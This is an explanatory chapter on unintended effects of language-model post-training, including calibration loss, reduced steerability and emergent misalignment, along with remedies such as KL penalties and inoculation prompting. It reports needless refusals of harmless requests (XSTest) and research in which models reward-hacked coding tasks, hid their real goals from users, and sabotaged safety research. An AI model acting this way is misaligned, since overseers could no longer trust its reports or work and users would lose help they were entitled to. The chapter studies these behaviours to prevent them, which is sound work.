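After RLHF, InstructGPT scored lower than GPT-3 on tasks that nobody had meant to change, a loss that Ouyang and colleagues called the *alignment tax*. It became worse at answering questions about a passage (the SQuAD benchmark), answering reading-comprehension questions that need arithmetic (DROP), picking the most sensible continuation of a description (HellaSwag) and translating French into English.

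Their remedy was the pretraining term described earlier:

$$\gamma\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(x)\big]$$

The coefficient γ, set to 27.8, controls this term's weight relative to the reward. With the term in place, InstructGPT overtook GPT-3 on HellaSwag and lost less on the other benchmarks, and labellers liked its responses about as much as before. It still trailed GPT-3 on SQuAD, DROP and translation. Strengthening the KL penalty instead, even to 100 times its usual coefficient, didn't fully restore the SQuAD and DROP scores, probably because the penalty covers only the prompts used in RLHF.

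A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that post-training barely changed scores on multiple-choice questions from a range of professional and academic exams. The base model averaged 73.7 per cent and the post-trained model 74.0 per cent. However, the model's *calibration* got worse. A well-calibrated model is right about 80 per cent of the time when it gives an answer a probability of 80 per cent. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts answers into groups by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the size of each group. On part of MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, this error rose from 0.007 to 0.074 after post-training.

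The formula for the RLHF optimum suggests how a model can lose calibration without losing accuracy. Suppose the base model gives its top answer a probability of 70 per cent and is right 70 per cent of the time. If the reward model scores that answer 0.3 points above the alternative, then at β = 0.1 the optimum raises its probability to about 98 per cent. The model still picks the same answer, so its exam score wouldn't change, but its confidence is now far too high. OpenAI didn't establish that this was the cause.

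Both results show what kinds of damage to look for, but developers have since changed their training recipes so much that the sizes of the losses are weak evidence of how much a current model would lose.

### What a comparison with the base model leaves unclear

The difference between an assistant's scores and those of its base model doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF. The assistant has also been through instruction tuning and safety training on filtered data, and it has learned a chat format that the base model wasn't trained on. Any of these could lower its scores. One conjecture is that restrictions on what the model may help with could account for most of the drop.

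Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, ran such a comparison on Llama-3.1. They gave base and post-trained versions the rising part of 100 simulated epidemics and asked for a range of forecasts up to 210 steps ahead. In each simulation, a public-health intervention later ended the growth. At the longest horizon, post-training increased the 70-billion-parameter model's forecast error at least tenfold on 41 per cent of the epidemics, and the 405-billion-parameter model's on 63 per cent. Neither model showed an increase this large on a control with steady linear growth and no crash.

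This is a large and specific loss, and a developer who tested only exam questions would have missed it. But Merrill and colleagues point out that their comparison doesn't separate the effects of RLHF from those of the rest of post-training. Labellers might have favoured confident extrapolation, or the instruction-tuning examples might have taught it. A developer who wanted to fix the forecasts wouldn't know which data to change.

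Differences in format can also make an undamaged ability look damaged. Han (2026), in *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, found that a model trained for safety often answered multiple-choice questions in prose. The scoring program rejected 416 of its responses as unreadable, but 146 of those named an option, which the program missed because the Latin letter was attached directly to Korean script. Refusals can be misleading too, because a model that declines a chemistry question gets no marks even if it could have answered correctly.

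The company has an easier task than these researchers because it can compare its assistant immediately before and after the training for candour. If the training has several stages, the company should save and test the model after each one. It also needs a control model like those in EMERGE, trained on the same prompts but with ordinary responses.

### Less varied responses

Concentrating probability on high-scoring responses harms calibration and also reduces variety. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk et al., 2024) compared RLHF with supervised fine-tuning, and this direct comparison avoids much of the bundling problem. On summarisation and instruction-following tasks, RLHF handled unfamiliar inputs better than supervised fine-tuning, but its outputs were substantially less varied.

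Whether less varied output counts as damage depends on the task. Most people who ask for the boiling point of ethanol want the same answer. But West and Potts found in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) that post-trained models did worse than base models on tasks that need unpredictable outputs. When asked for random numbers, for example, the post-trained models produced 7 too often.

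A narrow range of responses matters less if users can widen it by asking. The company wants its assistant to be candid by default but still able to write a fawning speech on request. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) tested whether training towards one side of a disagreement preserves this flexibility. It distinguishes *default collapse*, in which a model almost always takes one side when the prompt specifies none, from a loss of *steerability*, in which the model can no longer take the other side when told to.

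### When a model can no longer take the other side

Dierking and colleagues used 2,953 everyday questions from a benchmark called CDEval. Each question has two reasonable answers, which express opposite ends of one of six cultural-value dimensions:

- deference to authority or equal standing
- individual autonomy or loyalty to the group
- predictability or tolerance of uncertainty
- competitive success or care and quality of life
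- future benefits or nearer-term commitments
- enjoyment or restraint

One question, for instance, is whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. For each dimension, the researchers trained one copy of a model towards each end, which made twelve runs. They used supervised fine-tuning on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4, DPO on GPT-4.1 mini only, and RLHF on Llama-3.1 only. They kept 1,536 questions for testing, including all those about work or family.

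In the default test, the model answered a question without guidance. In the steering test, it received a principle describing one side and an instruction to follow that principle even against its own preference. In the recognition test, it only had to identify which answer matched the principle. A question in the last two tests counted as a success only if the model was right for both sides, so a model that always gave the same answer scored zero.

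These are the average results for supervised fine-tuning on Llama-3.1. The last column describes a further round of training, explained below.

| Measure | Before training | After training towards one side | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Takes either side when told to | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognises the answer for either side | 76% | 11% | 94% |
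| Free text: leans to the trained side by default (1–7) | 4.00 | 6.09 | 5.44 |
| Free text: takes the other side when told to (1–7) | 6.28 | 5.12 | 6.63 |

After only 48 of more than 1,300 training steps, the share of questions on which the model could take either side had fallen to 27 per cent. The loss also extended to work and family, which the training did not cover, and the final results there were almost the same as on other topics. GPT-4.1 mini and Gemma-4 showed the same pattern.

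The free-text scores are more reassuring. A score of 4 is neutral, and 7 means the response fully takes the requested side. When the researchers removed the answer options and told the trained model to argue for the other side, it still did so on average, though less strongly. All the training questions were multiple-choice, so some of the drop from 88 to 0.9 per cent probably reflects a habit tied to that format. A developer would need both tests to judge the damage, because multiple-choice questions alone would overstate it and free text alone would miss how badly the model now handled a choice between two options.

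Under DPO, the strength of the KL penalty strongly affected how steerable the model remained. At every setting, the model almost always took the trained side by default. At β = 2, it could still take either side on more than 80 per cent of questions, while at β = 0.05 it could do so on fewer than 25 per cent. Loosening the penalty over this range therefore removed most of the model's steerability while barely changing its default. (Dierking and colleagues define their β as the reciprocal of the coefficient used here, so their large values are small ones in this notation.)

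Under RLHF, too, the default moved further when the penalty was weaker. The model picked the trained side 52 per cent of the time at β = 0.2 and 92 per cent at β = 0.001. In free text, however, every RLHF model became harder to steer, and this loss grew with longer training rather than with a looser penalty. The two least steerable models came from runs with fairly strong penalties. The RLHF results are less certain than the others because many of these models gave little probability to either answer letter, and at some settings a third of the free-text answers were malformed.

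The researchers also added disagreement to the comparisons. When 25 per cent of the labels favoured the opposite side, the reward model still scored the majority's side higher on nearly every question, and at β = 0.001 the default was as one-sided as with unanimous labels. With a 55 to 45 split, the model picked the majority's side 70 per cent of the time. A company whose labellers mostly prefer blunt feedback could therefore end up with an assistant that is blunt with everybody.

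### Restoring recognition

A model that fails the steering test may be unable to tell which answer the instruction calls for, or it may identify the answer and still not give it. Dierking and colleagues found that steering and recognition mostly failed on the same questions, which suggests the first explanation.

They then trained the final Llama-3.1 models further, using only recognition questions, in which the model matches an answer to a stated principle. As the table shows, recognition and steerability both recovered to more than 90 per cent, and the models kept most of their trained default. This is encouraging because it shows that a model can have a strong default and still be flexible.

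The main experiment is weaker evidence about why steering had failed. The recognition and steering prompts are worded alike, so practice on one may have directly helped with the other. A second experiment, on opinion-survey questions that divide very liberal Democrats from very conservative Republicans, complicates the account, because training towards one group lowered steerability from 46 to 31 per cent while recognition rose from 13 to 33 per cent. The quick recovery in the main experiment resembles the return of a suppressed ability, but the researchers didn't measure how fast a model that had never had the ability would learn it.

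Each combination of model, method and value had a single training run, and the training was deliberately one-sided. Real post-training mixes many aims, so these figures show how one-sided training can affect steerability, not how much steerability a typical assistant has lost.

### Setting a target for the mix of perspectives

Recognition training repairs steerability and leaves the default one-sided. For questions on which the default itself should vary, Dierking and colleagues propose that the developer choose a target distribution, $q$, over perspectives, and add a penalty for departing from it:

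$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}[r] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \;-\; \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(p_\pi\,\|\,q)$$

Here $p_\pi$ gives the share of the model's responses that express each perspective, and λ sets the strength of the new penalty. At the optimum, the share for a perspective $s$ is a compromise between the share under ordinary RLHF and the target:

$$p^*(s) \;\propto\; p_{\mathrm{RLHF}}(s)^{\frac{\beta}{\beta+\lambda}}\; q(s)^{\frac{\lambda}{\beta+\lambda}}$$

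Suppose ordinary RLHF would give a 98 to 2 split between two perspectives and the developer wants 50 to 50. With β and λ both at 0.1, the optimum is 87.5 to 12.5. Raising λ to 0.9 brings it to about 60 to 40. Responses that express the same perspective have the same relative probabilities as under ordinary RLHF, so the reward can still favour clear responses over muddled ones. As long as λ stays fixed, no perspective in the target disappears, however weak the ordinary KL penalty becomes.

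In practice a language model has to judge which perspective each response expresses. The researchers tried the method in two runs, each rewarding one side of one value dimension and setting a target mix for another. In the first, the default probability of the rewarded side rose from 43 to 97 per cent, and the KL divergence from the target mix on the other dimension fell from 0.58 to 0.24. In the second, the probability rose from 82 to 91 per cent and the divergence fell from 1.12 to 0.67. To save computation, the method pools responses to different questions, so a model could meet the target overall while being one-sided on each question. The researchers also haven't tested whether the method protects steerability.

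### A change of style that removed warnings

Training for an apparently harmless feature can also have side effects. Han trained Qwen3.8-27B on 519 rewritten responses to make it write shorter, plainer Korean. The share of responses with bullet points fell from 97.3 to 0.6 per cent, and the typical response length fell from more than 1,300 characters to about 150. Han then measured two behaviours that the training had not targeted.

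One ability checked was giving required warnings when discussing investments, for example that customers could lose their principal. After the style training, the share of places where a strict text-matching detector found the required wording fell from 27.6 to 6.1 per cent of those where it belonged. A looser detector found a drop from 36.4 to 14.0 per cent.

Han tested whether brevity could explain this by telling both models how long their answers should be. At 100 or 200 characters, the difference between them disappeared. At 400 or 800 characters, the style-trained model still gave fewer warnings, but by only 3 to 5 percentage points rather than about 22. Han concludes that limiting length is enough to reproduce most of the loss in the starting model, but does not conclude that brevity caused the loss in the style-trained one. A later round of training on responses with the warnings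 raised the strict detector's figure to 94.5 per cent, although the answers stayed much shorter than the starting model's. Han acknowledges that the stored records are not enough to confirm which version of the model produced which responses.

The other behaviour was whether the model declined to answer questions about social groups when the text didn't contain the answer. For these questions, Han compared three style-trained models with three controls trained on the same prompts but with the original, unshortened responses. The style-trained models answered slightly more often than the starting model, by 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points, and the controls answered less often, by 1.4 to 1.6 points. The 2.3-point gap between the two groups is much larger than the noise, although only one of the three style-trained models differed clearly from the starting model. The effect therefore depended on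 the form of the responses and not just on fine-tuning in general, but further controls couldn't settle whether length, hedging or something else was responsible.

The same experiments show how a common bias score can mislead. After a round of safety training, the model gave 535 stereotyped answers to these questions, down from 1,397. Yet the stereotyped share of its answers rose from 86 to 93 per cent, because the training had reduced other answers at an even higher rate. A developer who looked only at the share would have concluded that safety training had made the model more prejudiced. On ordinary prompts, the same round also raised the share of responses containing non-Korean characters, mostly fragments of Chinese, from 5 to 21 per cent, a side effect few developers would have thought to guard against.

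### Refusing harmless requests

In the earlier worked example, training for candour raised refusals of harmless requests from 5 to 9 per cent. Safety training has long had the same side effect. *XSTest* (Röttger et al., 2023) contains 250 safe prompts that superficially resemble dangerous ones, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. The chat version of Llama 2, with its standard system prompt, fully refused 38 per cent of them.

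A reward that looks sensible can train a model to refuse harmless requests. Suppose training gives one point for answering a harmless request, takes away ten for answering a harmful one, and gives zero for any refusal. If the model can't tell which kind a request is, refusing scores higher on average whenever the chance of harm is above one in eleven. The model would therefore refuse every request with a 10 per cent chance of being harmful, though nine in ten of those would be harmless.

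OpenAI's answer is *safe-completion* training, which Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues describe in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025). Earlier training taught the model to decide whether a request was acceptable and then either comply or refuse. Safe-completion training instead scores the response, multiplying its helpfulness score by its safety score. If a user asks which household chemicals react dangerously, a full recipe might score 1 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety, a bare refusal 0.1 and 1, and general advice on safe storage 0.6 and 1. The products are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.6, so training favours the partial answer.

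OpenAI used the method for GPT-5 and reports that the resulting models were more helpful than models trained to refuse, were safer on questions with both harmless and harmful uses, and failed less severely when they did fail. OpenAI was evaluating its own method, and the result depends on how well the graders judge safety. A company that adopts the method also needs a new test for answers that are polite and safe but too vague to use, because counting refusals won't detect them.

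### Evidence that training can be selective

Other experiments have drastically changed a behaviour with little measurable loss elsewhere. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) first trained gpt-oss-20b, a small open reasoning model from OpenAI, to follow a written constitution with rules such as avoiding harm and never gaming an evaluation. After each stage, they tested it on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and IFBench, which measures instruction following. Scores on both fell after the first stage, in which the model learned from documents about the constitution, but returned close to the original level by the end. Testing only after the first stage would have shown an alignment tax that later training removed.

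The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward breaking a rule. In one experiment, they rewarded answers to harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems and penalised answers to the same requests when stated plainly. In models without the constitution training, the rate of seriously harmful answers to the rewritten requests rose from 8 to 82 per cent in 60 steps. The constitution-trained models took longer but reached about the same rate by step 120. In the other experiment, the models learned to cheat on programming tasks.

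Training changed the target substantially but did little damage to other capabilities. IFBench scores fell slightly after the first kind of training, and GPQA scores fell slightly after the second. Training that barely took effect could explain Qwen3.8-27B's near-perfect score on EMERGE, but it can't explain the small declines here.

The training affected other behaviour in ways that capability scores would not have revealed. All the models took harmful actions more often in simulated workplace scenarios after learning to answer the rewritten requests, and slightly more often after learning to cheat, but severe emergent misalignment stayed close to zero. The constitution had also taught the models to prefer American companies and certain cheeses, as a way of tracking how well its rules survived. The preference for the cheeses mostly lasted, but the preference for American companies often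 faded, even when the later training didn't reward breaking any rule.

Khursheed and colleagues studied one model with 20 billion parameters. They trained only an adapter (a small set of added parameters), which may have limited the damage.

### Why reinforcement learning may forget less

*RL's Razor*, first published in 2025, offers an explanation for this kind of selectivity. In the experiments, which Lambert describes, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal taught models new tasks in mathematics, science and tool use by reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning, then tested them on older tasks. The models trained by reinforcement learning had usually forgotten less when both methods had reached the same skill on the new task.

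Many tasks have more than one good answer. Suppose a model gives one correct answer a probability of 40 per cent, another correct answer 10 per cent, and wrong answers 50 per cent. Reinforcement learning here is *on-policy*, meaning it learns from responses the current model writes. The model produces the first correct answer more often than the second, and training rewards both. Ideally, their probabilities rise to 80 and 20 per cent, at a KL divergence of 0.69 from the starting model. Supervised fine-tuning instead trains the model to copy demonstrations. If these always use the second answer, the model ends up giving it every time, at a divergence of 2.30. Both models are now always right, but the second has moved much further from the starting model.

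To test whether distance from the starting model was what mattered, the researchers trained small networks to label images of even digits with any even digit and images of odd digits with any odd digit. They could then calculate the set of correct labels closest to the network's existing answers. Supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. The advantage therefore seems to come from staying close to the starting model, and reinforcement learning is one way to do that.

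Even if the company uses only demonstrations, it could therefore have the assistant write several responses to each essay. Its editors would then keep the most candid one and cut any remaining flattery, instead of writing a response from scratch. The examples would differ from the assistant's usual writing mainly in candour.

Staying close to the starting model helps only when there is a solution nearby. In the experiments by Dierking and colleagues, each question had two answers and training rewarded one of them, so reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning both trained the model towards the same response. That may be partly why RLHF, too, made their models harder to steer. The company is in a better position because feedback on an essay can be candid in many ways, so at least one of them is more likely to be close to what the starting model already does.

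## Keeping a trained behaviour within its intended situations

The company's training may leave every other ability intact and still make the model candid in the wrong places, such as condolence letters. OpenAI had a milder problem of this kind when its models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the habit came from a reward meant for one optional personality.

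### The creature words

After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked its responses for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175 per cent since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent. These increases didn't seem alarming, but the words became much more common with GPT-5.4.

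OpenAI then found that mentions of the creatures were concentrated among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality. This option added standing instructions to use playful language, which the model received as a system prompt before the user's message. Nerdy produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its mentions of "goblin". By these figures, the word was about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in others. But a third of the mentions went to users who hadn't chosen Nerdy.

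OpenAI used a reward to encourage the Nerdy style during reinforcement learning. Its researchers used Codex, the company's coding agent, to compare responses to the same task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2 per cent of the datasets they audited, the Nerdy reward tended to score the responses containing these words higher. Nobody had intended this preference, which presumably arose because mentioning a creature in a metaphor was an easy way to sound playful.

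OpenAI applied this reward only to responses written under the Nerdy prompt, but as creature words became more common under that prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it. Suppose that at first 5 per cent of Nerdy responses and 0.1 per cent of other responses mentioned goblins. If the Nerdy rate tripled to 15 per cent, the other rate would rise to about 0.3 per cent, a change a developer could easily overlook. We would expect equal proportional increases if training had made the words more likely everywhere, instead of teaching the model to use them in response to the Nerdy prompt.

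The habit then got into the training data. OpenAI reuses some of the responses that models write during reinforcement learning as examples for supervised fine-tuning. Some highly rewarded responses contained creatures, so fine-tuning taught the model to imitate them, and it then wrote more of them for later rounds to reuse. In the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, OpenAI found many examples with goblins and gremlins, as well as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most of the frogs were legitimate.)

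OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creature words and filtered out training data that contained them. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so it used creature words more often than GPT-5.4, although it never launched with the Nerdy personality. For Codex, OpenAI added an instruction that discourages these words. The instruction only suppresses the habit, and OpenAI published a command that deletes the instruction for users who want the creature words back.

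OpenAI describes no comparison run without the Nerdy reward, so its evidence for the cause is strong but observational. Bhalla and colleagues added mentions of goblins to a small share of their training data and showed, under controlled conditions, that training can spread such a habit.

### Emergent misalignment

Much worse behaviour can spread in a similar way. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on Python tasks in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws that the user hadn't asked for and the assistant didn't mention. The trained model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues report in *Conditional misalignment* (2026) that about 20 per cent of the model's answers to the test questions were misaligned, rising to 65 per cent when the prompts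 resembled coding tasks. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B.

The original study included two controls. In one, the assistant wrote secure code. In the other, it wrote the same insecure code, but the user requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class on security. Neither control model became broadly misaligned in the original tests. The second control shows that the insecure code alone doesn't cause the effect. The code suggests malice when the assistant hides the flaw from an unsuspecting user, but not when a teacher has asked for it.

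These experiments used supervised fine-tuning, so they apply most directly to instruction tuning. RLHF could limit the spread. It trains the model on its own responses, so it can't reward a behaviour the model never produces, and the KL penalty keeps the model near its starting point on the training prompts. Khursheed and colleagues saw almost no severe emergent misalignment when they rewarded bad behaviour in one small model, but Anthropic got a different result in its own training.

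### Anthropic's production study

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*. Their models learned to cheat on coding tasks during reinforcement learning, and then misbehaved in ways the researchers had not rewarded. Owain Evans, a co-author of the insecure-code study, described some of these in an interview with Qureshi (2026). When asked about its goals, a model reasoned privately that it really wanted as much reward as possible, but that people wouldn't like this. It then told the user that it aimed to be helpful and harmless. When the researchers had a model help with safety research in a real codebase, it tried to sabotage the work.

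The researchers then applied RLHF safety training with prompts that resembled ordinary chats. Dubiński and colleagues report that misalignment fell to zero on chat-like tests, but up to 70 per cent of it remained on agentic tests, in which the model carries out a task with tools. A developer who had tested the model only in conversation would have missed the problem.

In the study, bad behaviour learned through reinforcement learning on coding tasks spread further than anyone intended, and good behaviour learned through RLHF on chats didn't spread far enough. The second result is unsurprising because the RLHF objective applies its reward and KL penalty only to the training prompts.

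### Why narrow training spreads

One explanation, which Soligo, Turner and colleagues argue for in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026), is that a broad change is easier to learn than a narrow one. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues summarise the result in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), writing that the generally misaligned solution was much easier to reach than the narrow one, as measured by efficiency and stability.

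Training a model differently might still let it learn a narrow behaviour without misbehaving elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice, using several learning-rate schedules. They looked for a run that learned the advice better than another run but also behaved better on other questions. The differences they found were small, and shrank as they added test questions. Across most of their models and datasets, broad misalignment grew as the model fitted its training data more closely.

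This negative result covers one model, one dataset and one kind of change to the training. None of the schedules penalised the broad solution, and researchers who add such a penalty have come closer to a narrow one. Ordinary fine-tuning therefore tends to produce broad changes because they are easier to learn, but a developer may be able to prevent this.

It also doesn't predict which prompts the change will affect. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that the model's own representations do so fairly well, even before fine-tuning. They recorded the original model's internal activations on the training prompts and took the average. For each of 822 test prompts from real chatbot conversations, they then calculated

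$$d = 1 - \cos(a_{\text{test}}, \bar a_{\text{train}})$$

Here $a_{\text{test}}$ is the list of activations for the test prompt and $\bar a_{\text{train}}$ is the average for the training prompts. A distance of 0 means the two point in the same direction, and 1 means they are at right angles. GPT-5.4 scored how harmful each fine-tuned model's answers were. Prompts closer to the training data produced more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was −0.07.

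The relationship for individual prompts is probably weaker, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts at a time and reported the layer with the best correlation. In three of the four datasets (all except the insecure code), open-ended prompts also tended to be closer to the training data, so open-endedness may account for part of the result. Adding a few random tokens to a question could change the average harmfulness score by more than 50 points out of 100, and distance was a poor predictor of which additions would do this.

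Before it trains anything, the company could still use the method to rank its test prompts by their distance from the essay prompts, then look hardest for unwanted candour among the nearest ones. It should also vary the format, because Li and colleagues found that presenting the same bad content as code instead of advice roughly halved the misalignment in ordinary conversation.

Distance explains the security-class control less well, because both models learned the same insecure code from similar Python tasks. Evans prefers the explanation that fine-tuning changes the character the model plays. Pretraining text contains few characters who secretly sabotage Python code but are otherwise kind and honest. A generally malicious character fits the fine-tuning data equally well and is more common in pretraining text. Evans acknowledges that this isn't a full explanation, because neural networks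 can also learn very specific behaviours.

Another experiment supports this account. Betley's group trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer, along with 3,000 ordinary examples. When later prompts used the same unusual format as the 90 answers, the model sometimes called itself Hitler and became broadly misaligned. Each answer was harmless on its own, so checking the examples one by one wouldn't have revealed the problem.

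Other results fit this explanation less well. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) produced some misalignment by training a model to express unpopular tastes that hardly suggest malice, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. Li and colleagues also argue that a general evil persona can't explain their results, because models told to be evil didn't consistently behave worse on prompts similar to the training data. But this is mainly evidence against a persona that is the same in every context, and Dubiński and colleagues suggest that models can learn different personas for different contexts.

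In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested whether a shared character can link two behaviours. They trained models to predict ordinary web text mixed with 1,000 documents about an invented character. One character, Ducky, explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages human friendships. They then fine-tuned the models on 1,000 questions and answers that showed only the rubber-duck style. Afterwards, the models also urged users to let their friendships fade.

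Across three characters and two models, the behaviour that fine-tuning hadn't targeted appeared in 23 to 93 per cent of answers to questions designed to bring it out. It didn't appear after training on the documents alone or fine-tuning alone. The link was also fairly specific. When Hahm and colleagues fine-tuned one of the models on similar behaviours that the documents hadn't described, such as explaining science like a teacher, the untargeted behaviour appeared in at most 10 per cent of answers.

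The links could also form chains. The researchers added documents about another character, who discouraged friendships and recommended whisky. Fine-tuning on the rubber-duck style then led the model to recommend whisky in 64 per cent of answers. No document described both behaviours, so a developer could not have found the link by searching the data for documents that mention both.

These documents were more explicit than most pretraining text. For a character who loves owls and acacia trees, the instructions for writing the documents specified that anyone who doesn't love owls doesn't love acacia trees either, which may have made the link more specific. Hahm and colleagues leave open whether similar links form in realistic pretraining, but they cite Ibrahim and colleagues' finding that training models to be warmer could make them more sycophantic. The company could face the reverse problem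 if its model associates candid critics with unkindness.

The company could look for such links with little effort by asking its current model to be candid and seeing what else changes. In the same experiments, a system prompt that asked for the first behaviour also brought out the second in 45 to 56 per cent of answers. Hahm and colleagues also prevented the second behaviour by making the model unlearn it before fine-tuning, but they could do this only because they already knew what the behaviour was.

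These explanations are largely compatible. A broad change may be easier to learn, appear mostly on prompts that resemble the training data, and bring along behaviours that the model associates with the same character. Some of the spread may also come from the loss of earlier safety training. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on human answers to chemistry questions, even the most upvoted answers caused some broad misalignment, although the most downvoted caused more.

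### Adding examples of where the behaviour should not appear

The most obvious remedy is to add training examples from outside the intended situations. The company would mix its candid essay feedback with condolence letters, wedding toasts and other requests that the assistant should handle as before. This can work, but if the set of added examples is small, the model may learn only how to handle those examples.

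Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, in *Selective Generalization*, compared seven ways of using a limited set of protective examples. In one experiment, they trained a small Gemma model to find greatest common divisors. Some users in the training data proposed an answer and asked for confirmation, but their answer was always right, so the data contained no examples of sycophancy. The model improved at mathematics but also became more likely to confirm wrong answers, even on questions it answered correctly when asked directly. This happened most in mathematics but also with capital cities and medical advice.

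In the other experiment, Azarbal and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice and tried to keep the bad behaviour within medicine. They had about 300 examples of helpful and harmless answers on other subjects. Mixing these into the training data didn't improve the model's behaviour outside medicine. Giving them more weight did, but the model then learned the medical behaviour less well. A more varied set of protective examples worked better.

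The same examples were more useful in a KL penalty:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{protected}}}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big]$$

The first term is the ordinary fine-tuning loss. The second penalises changes on a separate set of protected prompts, $D_{\text{protected}}$, whereas the penalty in RLHF applies to the prompts used for the reward. The company could put prompts for condolence letters in this set without penalising any change in its essay feedback.

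Mixing trains the model to imitate one particular answer to each protected prompt, while the KL penalty keeps the probabilities of all possible answers close to their old values. Suppose the old model begins a condolence letter one way 60 per cent of the time and another way 40 per cent of the time. Training on an example with the first opening pushes that opening's probability towards 100 per cent, but the KL penalty is lowest at the original split. This may partly explain the difference. If the company sampled many answers from the old model and trained on all of them, mixing should have much the same effect as a penalty.

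In the medical experiment, the KL penalty and DPO gave the best trade-offs between learning the intended behaviour and limiting its spread. In the sycophancy experiment, gradient projection worked best. This method removes from each training update the part along the gradient for the protective examples. The KL penalty also looked promising, but the results varied a lot between training runs. No method eliminated the trade-off in either experiment.

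The choice of protected prompts mattered too. In the sycophancy experiment, only examples about greatest common divisors protected the model's answers on that topic. Azarbal and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they trained a model to assign colours to words, then reversed the colours for words about positive emotions. The model's accuracy on every other category fell to zero. Adding five words from another category usually restored some accuracy elsewhere, but accuracy on words about negative emotions was the hardest to recover. Those words were probably the closest in meaning to the ones whose colours had changed, which fits the results on distance. The company's protected prompts should therefore include cases close to the boundary, such as a grieving user who asks whether a eulogy reads well.

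A KL penalty is less suitable when the developer wants a behaviour to spread in some directions but not others. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested it in nine setups where the training data showed a wanted and an unwanted trait together, and only the wanted one was meant to generalise. The penalty, applied to varied neutral prompts, limited the spread of both traits and performed worst overall of the four existing methods compared, even with the best of three strengths chosen for each setup.

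The two studies have different goals, so their results don't contradict each other. The company wants candour to carry over from essays to business plans and job applications. It should leave those requests out of the protected set, because a penalty on them would hold back that change.

### Inoculation prompting

Another remedy, inoculation prompting, changes the training prompts but not the responses. The developer adds an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait, fine-tunes the model as usual, and removes the instruction when people use the model.

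Tan and colleagues demonstrated this with GPT-4.1. They wrote answers to mathematics questions in Spanish, all in capital letters, and wanted the model to learn only the capitals. During training, they added the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish." Without that prompt, the trained model answered in English and still often used capitals, though less reliably than after ordinary training. In a second dataset, half the answers were in Spanish and half in French. When they added the instruction only to the Spanish half, the model learned to answer in French.

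The fine-tuning loss helps to explain the effect. Suppose the original model gives a Spanish word a probability of 1 per cent, which adds 4.6 to the loss. If an instruction to speak Spanish raises the probability to 99 per cent, the word adds only 0.01, so training does little to make Spanish more likely. The capitals still have a low probability, so the model learns them. Tan and colleagues favour this explanation. They also found that the instruction had to describe the trait. A similar prompt that didn't mention flawed code failed to prevent misalignment from insecure code.

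Using the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training substantially reduced emergent misalignment from insecure code, reward hacking and unpopular tastes. The models still learned these narrow behaviours. Tan and colleagues suggest that the request in the security-class control had also worked as an inoculation.

Wichers and colleagues introduced the same technique in another paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025). They recommend trying several instructions on the model before training and choosing the one that best brings out the unwanted trait. If the company's candid examples are also rather cold, it could train with an instruction to be cold and remove that instruction afterwards. MacDiarmid and colleagues report that inoculation reduced misalignment by 75 to 90 per cent in their production reinforcement learning, and that Anthropic has begun to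 use it when training Claude.

Riché and colleagues point out that inoculation works poorly if no prompt can produce the unwanted trait. For example, a safety-trained model may refuse to write hate speech even when instructed to, so the instruction doesn't make hate speech in the training data less surprising to the model. During reinforcement learning, asking for the trait can also lead the model to try more bad strategies. Inoculation sometimes suppresses the wanted trait as well.

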